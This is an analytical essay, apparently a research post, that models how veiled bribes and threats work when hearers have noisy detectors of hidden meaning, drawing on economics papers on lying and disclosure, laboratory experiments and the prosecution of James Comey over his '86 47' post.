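Unlike the network defender, the driver wants a corrupt officer to guess right. This makes separation possible when R is above 1, meaning that each type of driver can reveal his type by what he says. Suppose every would-be briber offers money openly and only innocent drivers talk about "taking care of it here." Officers of both kinds then take that remark literally. A would-be briber who used it instead would get a $200 ticket, whereas an open bribe costs him $147.50 on average in the district with 5% honest officers, so he has no reason to switch.

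It also means a requester can hide too well. The network defender can gain only if the attacker finds the evidence too weak to act on. But the driver needs evidence strong enough for one officer and too weak for the other, so he needs some innocent speakers but not too many.

With the thresholds Lee and Pinker imagine, 80% for a corrupt officer and 99% for an honest one, this range can be narrow. Corrupt officers who go by the words alone take the money only if requesters make up at least 80% of the people who use the phrase. If the detector has a likelihood ratio of 8, honest officers break even on punishing alarms when that share is 92.5%, as found earlier. Corrupt officers still take the money at that share, so the mixed outcome can survive.

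The detector with a β of 0.9 and an α of 2% has a ratio of 45, which lowers break-even to 69%. Corrupt officers would have stopped accepting before the base rate fell that far, and the hint would have lost its purpose. Once the ratio is above about 25, the phrase can work as a hint only if requesters are willing to use it while honest officers punish every alarm. The range of completely safe hints described earlier closes at the same ratio. If β is too high for requesters to take that risk, using the phrase less often won't keep it working as a hint.

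### Detectable lies

Economists have also modelled speakers whose lies the hearer sometimes detects. In *Lies and consequences*, Balbuzanov (2019) considers a speaker who partly shares the hearer's interests but wants the hearer to choose a somewhat higher action than the truth warrants. The hearer detects a false claim with probability p and never mistakes a true claim for a false one. Complete honesty can then be an equilibrium even if p is below one half.

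When senders have to make precise claims, complete honesty is possible at intermediate values of p and at p = 1, but not at values just below 1. In the proof, a liar faces a gamble between the response to an undetected lie and the response to an exposed one. For the sender most tempted to lie, the expected loss from this gamble is p(1 − p) times the squared distance between the two responses. When p is close to 1, exposure is nearly certain and the loss is close to zero, so the sender can tell an obvious lie to get the response that the receiver reserves for liars.

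Sadakane and Tam describe a 2018 model by Dziuda and Salas in which the sender always wants the receiver to take the highest action possible. Senders with the worst news lie and claim to have very good news. Those with moderate news tell the truth, because a receiver who caught them exaggerating would assume they had the worst news. They resemble the innocent drivers who avoid a phrase that bribers use, though these senders fear a bad inference rather than arrest.

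In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025), better detection makes the sender lie more. The sender is like a politician who always wants war and commits in advance to a rule for when to claim that war is good. Suppose war is good one time in three and voters support it when they are at least 50% sure it is good. Without a detector, the politician claims that war is good whenever it is and half the time when it isn't, and he gets war two times in three. If voters detect half of all lies, a claim that passes undetected is more credible, so he can make the claim every time and still get war two times in three. He is worse off only if voters detect more than half of his lies.

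This is the opposite of a detector's effect on hints, where a lower false-positive rate leaves fewer requesters in the mixed outcome. The main reason is that Min and Ederer's politician loses nothing by being caught except that particular war, whereas an arrest harms the driver. The driver also can't commit to a policy, and he decides what to say only once he is stopped. Min and Ederer's detector also checks only the literal content of a message, as they say fact-checkers do in practice, so it would miss a literally true hint.

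In *Communication with Forgetful Liars*, Jehiel (2019) replaces the detector with repeated questions. A sender who has lied forgets what he said, so he risks contradicting himself in the next round. Jehiel uses this to explain why criminal investigators question people in elaborate ways. A driver who has only hinted has told no lie to forget, although an officer could ask him what he meant and ask again later.

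*Hyperbole, Litotes and Irony* (Gordon and Nöldeke, 2013) models indirect language. Departing from the truth directly lowers the speaker's utility, and random noise distorts the message on its way to the hearer. The speaker exaggerates if the hearer would react too weakly to a truthful message and understates if the hearer would react too strongly. The model can also have ironic equilibria, in which a larger true value leads to a smaller claim. But the noise affects only the message, and the hearer gets no separate evidence about what the speaker meant, so the speaker never has to consider how his wording affects the chance of detection.

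## Does a detector force vague but true answers into the open?

An officer who hears a hint can ask the driver what he meant. A driver who is afraid to lie can still say nothing or give a true but vague answer. Economists study such situations as verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold what he knows but can't say anything false. Their usual examples are firms and salesmen. Someone selling a used car, for instance, can show the buyer an inspector's report or withhold it, but he can't forge it.

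### Why silence can give everything away

Suppose the report grades the car from 1 to 5, and the buyer pays according to the grade he expects. A seller with a 5 shows his report. The buyer then knows that a silent seller has at most a 4, so a seller with a 4 does better to show his report too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing theirs. Economists call this unravelling. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) applies the same argument to firms deciding what to tell investors.

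Vague answers don't help the seller either. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) proves this for a salesman whose reports may be as vague as he likes but never false. The salesman could always report everything precisely, so he chooses a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an estimate of the product. The buyer therefore never underestimates a product compared with full disclosure. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is also right on average, so he can't overestimate some products without underestimating others. Since he never underestimates, he never overestimates either, and a vague report leaves him with the same estimate as full disclosure. If the salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer concludes that it just meets it. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

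The proof makes a strong assumption, which Milgrom points out himself. The buyer can, in effect, check the statement "I have reported everything I know", so he can tell when the salesman is concealing something. The unravelling result therefore already assumes that the buyer can detect withholding perfectly.

### Sellers with nothing to disclose

Some sellers never had their car inspected and can't prove that they have no report. Similarly, an innocent driver can't prove that he never had a bribe in mind. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) used this kind of uncertainty to explain why managers withhold information, and many later disclosure models build on it.

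Let quality be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let k be the share of sellers who have a report. Sellers without one don't know their car's quality, which is ½ on average. Those with a report withhold it if quality is below some cut-off y, so their cars are worth y/2 on average. The buyer values a silent seller's car at the average over both groups:

value of silence = [(1 − k)·½ + k·y·(y/2)] / [(1 − k) + k·y]

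A seller exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way, so this value must equal y. With k = 0.75, the equation simplifies to 3y² + 2y − 1 = 0, which gives y = 1/3.

We can check this with 400 sellers, of whom 300 have a report. Of those 300, 100 have a quality below 1/3 and keep quiet, and their average quality is 1/6. The 100 sellers without a report also keep quiet, and their average is 1/2. The average over all 200 quiet sellers is 1/3, which is what buyers pay them, so a seller with a report gains from keeping quiet exactly when the car's quality is below 1/3. The sellers without a report lose, because they are paid 1/3 for cars worth 1/2 on average.

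### Adding a noisy detector

Now give the buyer a detector that responds to concealment. It gives an alarm for a seller who is withholding a report with probability β = 0.8, and for a seller who has none with probability α = 0.2. The equations below extend Dye's model and don't come from a published paper. The buyer now has two values for silence, one after an alarm and one after no alarm:

V(alarm) = [(1 − k)·α·½ + k·y·β·(y/2)] / [(1 − k)·α + k·y·β]

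V(no alarm) = [(1 − k)·(1 − α)·½ + k·y·(1 − β)·(y/2)] / [(1 − k)·(1 − α) + k·y·(1 − β)]

A seller who withholds a report doesn't know whether he will set off the alarm, so at the cut-off

y = β·V(alarm) + (1 − β)·V(no alarm)

The solution is y ≈ 0.264. Of the 400 sellers, about 79 now withhold a report, and 63 of those set off the alarm. So do 20 of the 100 sellers who have no report. The buyer values silence at 0.220 after an alarm and at 0.439 after no alarm. A withholding seller therefore gets 0.8 × 0.220 + 0.2 × 0.439 = 0.264 on average, as the cut-off requires. A seller who has no report gets 0.2 × 0.220 + 0.8 × 0.439 = 0.395 on average, up from 0.333.

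A detector that catches four in five concealers brings only about a fifth of the hidden reports into the open (21 of 100). Ebert and Schneider (2017), in *Is there more voluntary disclosure if investors are better informed?*, explain why the effect is smaller than one might expect. Better detection makes investors more likely to catch a silent manager, but it also makes silence more credible when they don't. In their model, the first effect is stronger for many distributions of quality, including an even spread, so disclosure rises. Dye (1998), in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, had already found an effect in the same direction in a model where buyers bid for the firm.

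Ebert and Schneider assume that investors never suspect a manager who has nothing to hide. In the car example, a β of 0.8 would lower the cut-off to 0.155 without false alarms, instead of 0.264 with them. False alarms protect concealers because a buyer who gets an alarm must allow for the chance that the seller has no report, which is about 24% in this example.

The table includes the aggressive, equal-error and conservative detectors from earlier.

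| Detector | β | α | Cut-off | Value after an alarm | Value after no alarm | Average for sellers without a report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useless | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Noisy | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.264 | 0.220 | 0.439 | 0.395 |
| Aggressive | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.200 | 0.197 | 0.497 | 0.440 |
| Equal error rates | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.476 | 0.444 |
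| Conservative | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.162 | 0.092 | 0.464 | 0.460 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If β equals α, the alarm carries no information, so silence has the same value with or without it, and the cut-off returns to Dye's 1/3. If the detector is perfect, the cut-off condition becomes y = y/2, so y is zero and every seller with a report discloses it.

### Why honest sellers gain

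Sellers without a report do better with every informative detector in the table, even though some of them set off false alarms. The reason is that buyers pay the right price on average. Sellers who withhold a report get y for cars worth y/2, so the k·y of them are overpaid by k·y²/2 in total. This money comes from the sellers who have no report, who therefore receive an average of

½ − k·y² / [2(1 − k)]

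They gain whenever the cut-off falls, and any detector with β above α lowers it. With the noisy detector, their average loss from other people's concealment shrinks from 0.167 to 0.105. But the one in five who sets off a false alarm gets 0.220, less than he would have got with no detector.

This possibility does not appear in the bribery model. An innocent driver gets his ticket whether the officer suspects him or not, so he gains nothing when the detector doesn't flag him, while an alarm may get him arrested. The officer also has to choose between an arrest and a ticket, so he may ignore the detector if requesters are rare. A buyer, by contrast, can lower his offer slightly on weak evidence. Even if only 5% of sellers have a report, a detector with a β of 0.9 and an α of 0.1 lowers the cut-off from 0.494 to 0.456.

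A harsh penalty would remove the gain. Suppose a seller who sets off the alarm loses the sale and pays a penalty F, measured as a share of the price of a perfect car. With the noisy detector, a penalty of 0.125 is enough to make every seller with a report disclose it. Sellers without a report then get 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2F on average, which falls below the original 0.333 once F exceeds a third. Honest speakers can therefore benefit from a noisy detector if hearers respond by degrees, or if the penalty for a false alarm is mild, unlike an arrest.

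### When the detector finds the hidden report

Ebert and Schneider show that sellers disclose less when a detector can reveal the report itself as well as the fact that the seller has one. A seller caught withholding gets exactly the price he would have got by disclosing, so he risks nothing by keeping quiet. Undetected silence also becomes more credible. In the car example, a detector that finds 80% of hidden reports and gives no false alarms raises the cut-off from 0.333 to about 0.442.

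The buyer still learns more with this detector. Without a detector, he never sees a third of the reports that exist. With it, sellers hold back 44% of the reports, but he finds four-fifths of those, so only about 9% stay hidden.

*Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) shows what can happen when the news may also be unreliable. After the manager discloses or stays silent, the market gets a news report that either gives the firm's true value or is pure noise, and investors can't tell which. When the manager knows nothing, the news is always noise. If managers disclosed every value above a fixed cut-off, news above the cut-off about a silent firm would have to be fake, because a manager who knew it to be true would have announced it. Such news would make it more likely that the manager knew nothing, so the price after silence would jump at the cut-off,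 and managers just above it would want to stay silent. In equilibrium, managers with middling values disclose only some of the time, and more often when the value is higher. Outside evidence about the content crowds out voluntary disclosure, as it does when investors discover the truth, but Frenkel and colleagues note that the market need not end up knowing less.

Whether a detector brings answers into the open therefore depends on what it detects. Someone has a reason to speak when there is evidence that he is hiding something, but less reason when the evidence points to what he is hiding.

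### Do people see through vague answers?

All of these results rely on hearers drawing the right conclusion from silence or vagueness. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann's *Spin Doctors* (2021) tested whether they do in a laboratory experiment with 158 participants in Munich. In each of 15 rounds, a sender saw a number from 0 to 5, each equally likely, and a receiver guessed it. The sender earned more when the guess was higher, and the receiver earned more when the guess was closer to the true number. In one treatment, the sender could send any range that contained the true number. In the other, the sender had to give the exact number or stay silent.

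If every receiver were fully rational, receivers would work out the sender's number in both treatments. But some receivers may be naive and take a message at face value. A sender with a 2 should then say "between 2 and 5". A sophisticated receiver will guess 2, while a naive one will guess the middle of the range, 3.5.

Senders most often sent a range from their true number up to 5, except that those with a 1 more often kept silent. Receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom of the range, where sophisticated receivers should guess, and in the middle, where naive ones should. On average, receivers guessed a quarter of the way up the range, but the true number was only 13% of the way up. Deversi and colleagues classified 57% of receivers as sophisticated.

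Senders disclosed in 51.5% of rounds when they had to be precise or silent, compared with 75% when they could be vague. Under the stricter rule, senders with a 0 or a 1 almost never disclosed, while 40% of those with a 2 did, as did more than 80% of those with higher numbers. Receivers also overestimated the number after silence, though by less than after vague messages. They guessed about 1.65 on average, when the true average was about 1.25.

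It is less clear that banning vagueness improved communication overall. Naive receivers made significantly smaller mistakes under the precise rule, but the effect across all receivers was not significant. An earlier version of *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2018) reported no average effect in the raw data. The effect becomes significant if one counts only senders who followed the theory's best strategy, as senders did in 70% of rounds. That subset was chosen after the fact, so the result is weaker evidence than an effect for everyone would have been. The overall effect was not significant largely because of 12 rounds out of 1,185 in which a sender with a 5 inexplicably kept quiet, 11 of them under the precise rule.

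A detector also has less effect when some hearers are naive. Suppose 43% of car buyers are naive, meaning that they value any silent seller's car at 0.5 and ignore alarms. Without a detector, the cut-off is then 0.407, compared with 0.333 when all buyers are sophisticated. The noisy detector lowers it only to 0.376, less than half the fall it produces when all buyers are sophisticated.

A rule can sometimes force people to be specific when a detector can't. Deversi and colleagues mention the German product tester Stiftung Warentest, which doesn't let firms advertise a vague verdict such as "very good" without the exact mark. They also discuss American criminal trials. Defendants may refuse to testify, but most courts hold that those who do testify must answer questions on every relevant issue, so they can't give a selective account.

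### Words instead of numbers

Unlike the Munich experiment, *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) let senders lie, and found that many preferred to be imprecise. In the first study, 500 senders each told a receiver how likely the receiver was to draw a red ball from a box. Half of them chose between a number and a phrase such as "it is probable". Senders sometimes earned more if the receiver's estimate was accurate, and at other times if it was high or if it was low. In the second study, academic researchers described the effect found in a research paper to government policymakers.

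When both sides wanted accuracy, senders chose words only 14% of the time in the first study and 13% in the second. An incentive to persuade raised these figures by 25 and 29 percentage points. The other half of the senders in the first study chose between a number and a ten-point range, such as "between 55 and 65 percent". The incentive raised their use of ranges by 30 percentage points. This suggests that imprecision itself attracted the senders, since a range has none of the other qualities of words.

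Most senders were reluctant to misstate a number. Even with an incentive to persuade, 76% of the numbers in the first study were no more than 3 points off in the profitable direction. But senders who preferred words slanted their words more than their numbers. The gap between those who wanted a high estimate and those who wanted a low one was 10.5 points wider in words. Thaler and colleagues interpret this as a desire for plausible deniability. If the true chance is 57%, for example, a sender can avoid the lie "60 percent" by saying "between 55 and 65 percent", which is true.

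The slant moved estimates in the intended direction. Receivers' estimates were 22.7 points higher when the sender wanted a high estimate than when he wanted a low one. Policymakers' estimates were 22% higher when the researcher wanted a high estimate than when the researcher wanted accuracy.

### Weak evidence from someone with an agenda

A hearer can also discount a true statement because the speaker would have said something stronger if he could. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, describe this with a Rational Speech Act model, which is a probabilistic model of speakers and hearers who reason about each other. It starts with an imaginary literal hearer, who believes whatever the words say. A speaker chooses words according to what they would make this hearer believe, with

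score of an utterance = ln(belief in the truth) + λ · ln(belief in what the speaker wants)

The speaker is more likely to choose an utterance with a higher score. The weight λ measures how much he wants to persuade, and when λ is zero he only wants to inform. The real hearer then uses Bayes' rule to infer the state of the world from how likely such a speaker would be to say this in each possible state.

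To test the model, Barnett and colleagues had 723 people play a game in which a contestant sees five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, and shows one to a judge. The contestant wins if the judge decides that the average length is above 5 inches or, in some versions, below it. Suppose every whole-inch length is equally likely and a contestant who wants theLONG answer shows a 6-inch stick. The judge should expect the five sticks to average 5.2 inches if he picked it at random, but only 3.8 if he picked the longest, because none of the others can then be longer than 6 inches. For a 9-inch stick, the expected average falls only from 5.8 to 5.6.

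Participants predicted which stick a contestant would show, then played the judge. Two-thirds expected him to show his strongest evidence. A 6-inch stick backfired with this group, lowering their average belief that the sticks were long to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The others stayed at 50.1. The model that used people's expectations fitted the data better than models without social reasoning, but only narrowly given the margins of error. The experiment measured expectations without manipulating them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

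Barnett and colleagues don't include a detector of hidden agendas in their model, but one is easy to add. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that a contestant shows his longest stick or picks one at random. After seeing a 6-inch stick, the judge should expect an average of 4.6 inches. With a detector whose β is 0.8 and α is 0.2, an alarm lowers this estimate to 4.2, and no alarm raises it to 5.0. A contestant who picked at random then gets 4.8 on average, which is closer to the correct 5.2 than the 4.6 he would get without a detector. As with the car sellers who have no report, the honest speaker gains because the judge adjusts his estimate by degrees.

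But an alarm may not be enough to make people sceptical. Every judge learned from the game's instructions what the contestant wanted, and a third still didn't expect him to lead with his best evidence. Thaler and colleagues told half their receivers what the sender stood to gain, and even those receivers corrected for it too little.

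## Do detectors affect veiled threats differently?

A veiled request works only if the hearer is willing to grant it, as when the officer who hears the driver's hint is corrupt. But a shopkeeper who is told that it would be a shame if something happened to his store doesn't want to pay, and would gladly have the racketeer arrested. The racketeer needs the same person to understand and believe the threat but be unable to prove it.

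A detector therefore can't help a friendly hearer without also helping a hostile one. Any evidence that persuades the shopkeeper to pay also brings him closer to having something to report. Speaking plainly is also a worse option for threats than for bribes, because an open bribe still succeeds with a corrupt officer, while an open threat gives every target grounds for a complaint. This may partly explain why participants in Lee and Pinker's online experiment expected speakers to be direct about a bribe more often than about a threat.

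### Paying and reporting

Suppose the target complies once the probability that the speaker means a threat reaches κ, but reports the speaker instead once it reaches τ. This model and the results below are unpublished extensions of the work on bribes.

The threshold for complying depends on the demand and the damage. Let m be the demand, D the damage, and r the share of threateners who would carry out the threat if the target refused. If the target thinks there is a probability P that the remark is a threat, ignoring it costs him P·r·D on average. He does better to pay when this is more than m, so

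κ = m / (r·D)

Suppose the racketeer wants $500, the damage would be $4,000, and one threatener in four would go through with it. The expected damage is then $1,000, so κ is 500/1,000, or 0.5. The threshold for reporting, τ, is now the target's standard of proof instead of the officer's.

We can reasonably put κ below τ when the demand is small compared with the damage. A shopkeeper who pays by mistake loses $500, but one who reports by mistake accuses an innocent person, and even a correct report may bring retaliation. The order can reverse if κ is higher or τ is lower. If the racketeer demands $950, κ rises to 0.95. A bank with a security department may report a remark that it thinks is only 20% likely to be a threat. When τ is below κ, a target who becomes more suspicious reports the speaker before he would pay, so a detector cannot help the threatener.

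### A mediocre detector helps the threatener

Suppose 30% of the people who make the remark mean it as a threat, κ is 0.5 and τ is 0.9. Without a detector, the target ignores the remark. If he has a detector with a β of 0.8 and an α of 0.2, an alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by 4, from 3/7 to 12/7. That is a probability of about 63%, so he pays. If β is 0.95 and α is 0.02, an alarm multiplies the odds by 47.5 and raises the probability to about 95%, so he reports the speaker.

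The table adds intermediate detectors and assumes that a report costs the threatener $9,500. In every row, the target ignores the remark if there is no alarm.

| β | α | Probability of a threat after an alarm | Target's response | Threatener's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No detector | – | 30% | Ignores it | $0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 39% | Ignores it | $0 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 63% | Pays | $400 |
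| 0.90 | 0.10 | 79% | Pays | $450 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 89% | Pays | $475 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 95% | Reports | −$9,025 |

The threatener gains from better detectors until the alarm's likelihood ratio reaches 21, then suddenly loses a great deal. With β at 0.95, the loss comes when α falls below about 4.5%. Pawlick and colleagues also found that a better detector can help a deceiver, but their deceiver wants the other side to guess wrongly, while the racketeer gains because the shopkeeper guesses right.

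The threatener gains from a detector only if his words were too vague to work without one. Without a detector, any wording that leaves the target between 50% and 90% sure it is a threat would earn him $500 every time. With the detector at 0.8 and 0.2, no wording is certain to work, because the target would have to be at least 80% sure from the words alone to pay without an alarm, but at most 69% sure to avoid reporting after one. His best result is then $400, so even a mediocre detector hurts a threatener who can choose his words freely. It helps one who has to rely on a vague phrase, perhaps because the next clearer one would amount to proof.

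In the bribery model, a good detector could lead drivers to offer money openly, but with threats it makes the threatener keep quiet, because a target who is certain of a threat reports it.

### Targets who pay and then report

A shopkeeper can also pay and then call the police. If he does both after every alarm from the best detector in the table, the threatener loses $8,550 on average instead of $9,025, so the payment reduces the loss only slightly.

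Paying can also produce evidence. An innocent customer who remarked on the nice store would be baffled by an envelope of cash and hand it back. Suppose every racketeer takes the envelope and only one innocent person in twenty does. Taking it then multiplies the odds of a threat by 20, which raises the probability from 63% to about 97%. The shopkeeper now has enough evidence to report the threat, even though his detector was mediocre. A careful threatener would therefore want payment in a form with its own innocent explanation, such as a cleaning contract. Some demands, such as telling an employee to drop a complaint, leave almost no trace.

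### When threateners adapt

So far the base rate has stayed at 30%, but more people will make hints if hints start to work. Suppose 70 innocent people make the remark regardless, and plenty of would-be threateners will use it if they expect to gain. The table shows how many threateners there must be before the target pays, and how many before he reports, when the alarm sounds or, if he has no detector, when he hears the remark.

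| Detector | Target pays above | Target reports above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70 threateners | 630 threateners |
| β = 0.8, α = 0.2 | 17.5 | 157.5 |
| β = 0.95, α = 0.02 | 1.5 | 13.3 |

Without a detector, nobody takes the phrase seriously, so the original 30 threateners earn nothing. With the mediocre detector they start getting paid, which attracts others until there are about 157 and the phrase has become a common threat. With the good detector they lose money and drop out until about 13 remain.

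In both cases, threats settle at a frequency that leaves targets equally willing to pay or report after an alarm. A threatener breaks even when targets report 5% of alarms and pay after the other 95%, since 0.95 × $500 equals 0.05 × $9,500. The good detector makes threats much rarer, but most of the remaining targets still pay.

### Bluffers and resolved speakers

A detector of meaning gives the same result for a bluffer as for a resolved speaker, who would carry out his threat. Each earns $400 if the detector is mediocre and gets reported if it is good. The bluffer arguably depends more on being understood at once, because a resolved speaker can break a window and try again if the shopkeeper misses the hint.

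A detector of resolve separates the two. Suppose the shopkeeper is certain that the racketeer is making a threat but has no proof, so a report would be pointless. One threatener in four is resolved to carry out the threat, so refusing costs $1,000 on average. The shopkeeper would pay a demand for $500 but not one for $1,500. Now suppose he has a detector that gives an alarm for 80% of resolved speakers and 20% of bluffers. An alarm raises the chance that the racketeer is resolved to 57% and the expected damage to about $2,290. Without an alarm, they fall to about 8% and $310. He would therefore pay either demand after an alarm and refuse both otherwise.

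| Demand | Evidence about resolve | Resolved speaker's average gain | Bluffer's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | None | $500 | $500 |
| $500 | Noisy | $400 | $100 |
| $500 | Perfect | $500 | $0 |
| $1,500 | None | $0 | $0 |
| $1,500 | Noisy | $1,200 | $300 |
| $1,500 | Perfect | $1,500 | $0 |

When the demand is small, bluffers benefit from the reputation of resolved speakers, and any evidence that distinguishes the two hurts bluffers most. When the demand is large, resolved speakers need that evidence to get anything, and bluffers benefit from its false alarms.

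Evidence of resolve also affects how vague a threat can be. If it raises r from 25% to 57%, κ for the $500 demand falls from 0.5 to about 0.22. The shopkeeper will now pay after a remark that is only 30% likely to be a threat, even without a detector of meaning. His standard for reporting need not fall nearly as much, since he still has to show what the racketeer meant. A man with a known record of burning down shops can therefore get his way with words that would be useless to a stranger. (The record would also make the remark more likely to be a threat, which helps him with the payment but brings a report closer.)

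### What the law requires

American law on threats mainly concerns what the speaker meant to convey. Reason's *Whatever Evidence the DOJ Has Against James Comey, It Cannot Transform* (2026) describes *United States v. Fuller*, a 2004 case in which a federal appeals court held that a person can be guilty of threatening the president without intending to act on the threat. Prosecutors had to show that the defendant wanted others to take it seriously. A bluffer can therefore face the same charge as someone who intends to carry out the threat.

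In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court set the minimum that prosecutors must prove about a speaker's state of mind. The words must be a "true threat", a serious expression that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. The speaker must also have been at least reckless, meaning he "consciously disregarded a substantial risk that his communications would be viewed as threatening violence". Prosecutors don't have to prove that he wanted to frighten anyone.

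The recklessness standard makes hinting riskier. A racketeer can plausibly deny that he meant to threaten a shopkeeper, but it is harder to deny noticing that the remark might sound like a threat, especially since he was relying on the shopkeeper to notice. The standard can also reach people who meant no threat. Someone who jokes about a neighbour's shop burning down, despite realising that the neighbour may take it seriously, could be reckless. Prosecutors still have to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, but they don't have to prove that the speaker intended a threat. Courts should therefore convict a larger share of both those who meant a threat and those who didn't than they would under a rule that requires intent.

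### The "86 47" case

The prosecution of James Comey, the FBI director whom President Trump fired in 2017, depends on both what his post meant and what he had in mind. On 15 May 2025, Comey posted a photograph on Instagram of seashells on a North Carolina beach that formed the numbers "86 47", with the caption "Cool shell formation on my beach walk". Trump is the 47th president, and to "eighty-six" something is slang for getting rid of it. Comey deleted the post the same day and wrote that he hadn't realised some people associated the numbers with violence.

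On 28 April 2026, a federal grand jury indicted Comey on two counts of threatening the president, which carry a combined maximum sentence of ten years (Michigan Public, 2026). Commentators disagree about what prosecutors must prove. *Reason* says that the first count requires an intention to threaten, while recklessness is enough for the second. Parloff (2026), in *The FBI proved Comey's innocence. The DOJ indicted anyway*, says that both require him to have made the threat "knowingly and willfully", the words the indictment uses for each.

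In its brief opposing dismissal, the United States (2026) calls the post a coded message to Comey's followers to kill Trump or "get rid of" him, a phrase it treats as a euphemism for killing. It cites a slang dictionary that gives "to kill" as one meaning of "86", several attempts on Trump's life, and a relative of Comey's who read the post as a call for violence. It also points to Comey's novel, due out five days later, in which a media personality's words inspire his fans to attack his enemies. The government argues that a jury should decide what the post meant after hearing the evidence.

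*James B. Comey Jr.'s Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (Comey, 2026) makes three main arguments. First, "86" ordinarily means to throw out or reject, and people have used it with a president's number as a political slogan against Obama, Trump and Biden. Second, even if the message were read as violent, it would be political hyperbole, which the First Amendment protects. As Lawfare recounts, the Supreme Court in *Watts v. United States*, the leading precedent, overturned the conviction of a protester who said that if he ever had to carry a rifle, he would want President Johnson in his sights first. Third, a veiled call for other people to act violently would not be a threat, because Comey would not be saying that he meant to do anything himself.

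The third answer depends on the difference between a threat and a request. A coded message asking followers to kill someone would be a veiled request, because it works only if one of Comey's roughly 200,000 followers is willing to act. The post also demanded nothing of Trump. The government's description therefore fits a veiled request better than a veiled threat, although the charges are for threats. The indictment doesn't charge incitement, and the defence says the post would not amount to it even on the violent reading.

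The slogan's popularity makes the words weak evidence of a threat. Parloff reports that Amazon sellers offered more than 200,000 products with "8645", "8646" or "8647" on them between January 2017 and the day of the post. The morning after the post, the Secret Service told agents to treat "8647" as a possible coded threat. The agency dropped the policy that night, and a senior official wrote that agents couldn't be expected to document every reference. If, for illustration, one user of the slogan in a thousand meant a threat, an alarm from the better detector above would raise the probability of a threat to only about 4.5%. Reaching 90% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 9,000.

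Investigators therefore needed evidence about Comey himself, and spent much of an 11-month investigation looking for signs that he had learned a violent meaning of "86" while prosecuting the mafia. According to Parloff, who strongly opposes the prosecution, they found nothing relevant in the FBI's file on his main mafia case or in 36 trial transcripts. Salvatore Gravano, a former mobster who testified in that case, told investigators that "86" meant "kill" to him, but he didn't recall discussing it with Comey. John Gleeson, a former mafia prosecutor and judge, said in a declaration for the defence that he had never come across that usage.

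Gravano also said that mobsters avoided such terms around law enforcement. If he is right, the files probably wouldn't contain the term whether or not Comey knew it, so the failed search is only weak evidence that he didn't. But it also leaves prosecutors without the evidence they were looking for. Tucker (2026), in *'No serious dispute' that Comey's seashell post could be read as a Trump threat*, reported for the Associated Press that prosecutors deny the search disproved their theory and maintain that Comey acted "at least recklessly".

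Two minutes before Comey posted the photograph, his wife sent him a definition of "86" as "to get rid of or refuse service". This is one of the most direct pieces of evidence, and it is as ambiguous as the post. It supports his account on the defence's reading of "get rid of", but prosecutors can say that he had just seen the euphemism.

Judge Louise Flanagan has postponed James Comey's arraignment from September 2026 to January 2027 and his trial to February, according to *Federal case against former FBI Director James Comey in New Bern delayed* (Weston, 2026). On 23 October, Roberts thought the case might well go to trial (*Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*, 2026). A week later, CBS News' *DOJ and Comey's lawyers to face off in court today* reported that the judge had not yet ruled on Comey's motions to dismiss the case as a selective and vindictive prosecution.

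## Does an alarm remove plausible deniability?

So far, a speaker could deny a hint as long as the hearer's belief that he meant it stayed below a standard of proof, and an alarm removed deniability by pushing the belief above that standard. But people also hint when the hearer has almost no doubt about what they mean. In Lee and Pinker's experiment, participants typically judged that an officer who heard a thinly veiled offer would be 99% sure it was a bribe. Philosophers have several explanations of how a speaker can deny such an obvious meaning, and these explanations differ on what an alarm would change.

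### Nearly certain without knowing

In *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, Peet (2024) describes a driver, Bassa, who tells an officer that he has plenty of cash and asks whether they could settle the matter right now. Bassa is clearly offering a bribe, and we can normally hold people responsible for what they have clearly done, yet the officer can't hold Bassa responsible. Peet argues that this is because she has good reason to be almost certain that he is offering a bribe, but doesn't know it.

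He compares her position to a case about a rodeo. A thousand people attend, but only ten bought tickets. The chance that any one attendee, say Mickaël, got in without paying is 99%, but most people feel it would be wrong to convict him on that evidence. Similarly, someone with a ticket in a huge lottery can be almost sure that it will lose, but he doesn't know it, because his could be the ticket that wins. To the officer, Bassa is like a random draw from a large population, a few of whom are naive enough to think they can pay a fine at the roadside.

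Peet assumes that we can't properly blame someone for an act unless we know he did it, and says his account depends on this. Other responses require only a high probability. If Bassa is very likely offering a bribe, a corrupt officer can take his money and an honest one can warn him that bribery is illegal, but punishing him requires knowledge. This is another reason for the difference between corrupt and honest officers' responses that makes hinting worthwhile.

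A detector reading is also statistical evidence. With a base rate of 50%, an alarm from the conservative detector described earlier makes the officer 98.8% sure. About 12 of every 1,000 speakers who set it off are innocent, and she can't tell which, so she is in much the same position as someone judging Mickaël. If the false-positive rate fell from 1% to 0.01%, only about one alarm in 8,000 would be false, but the evidence would still be statistical, like the odds that a lottery ticket will lose. In the earlier calculations, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of about 25 was enough to leave no hint completely safe, but if alarms are like lottery tickets, no ratio is high enough.

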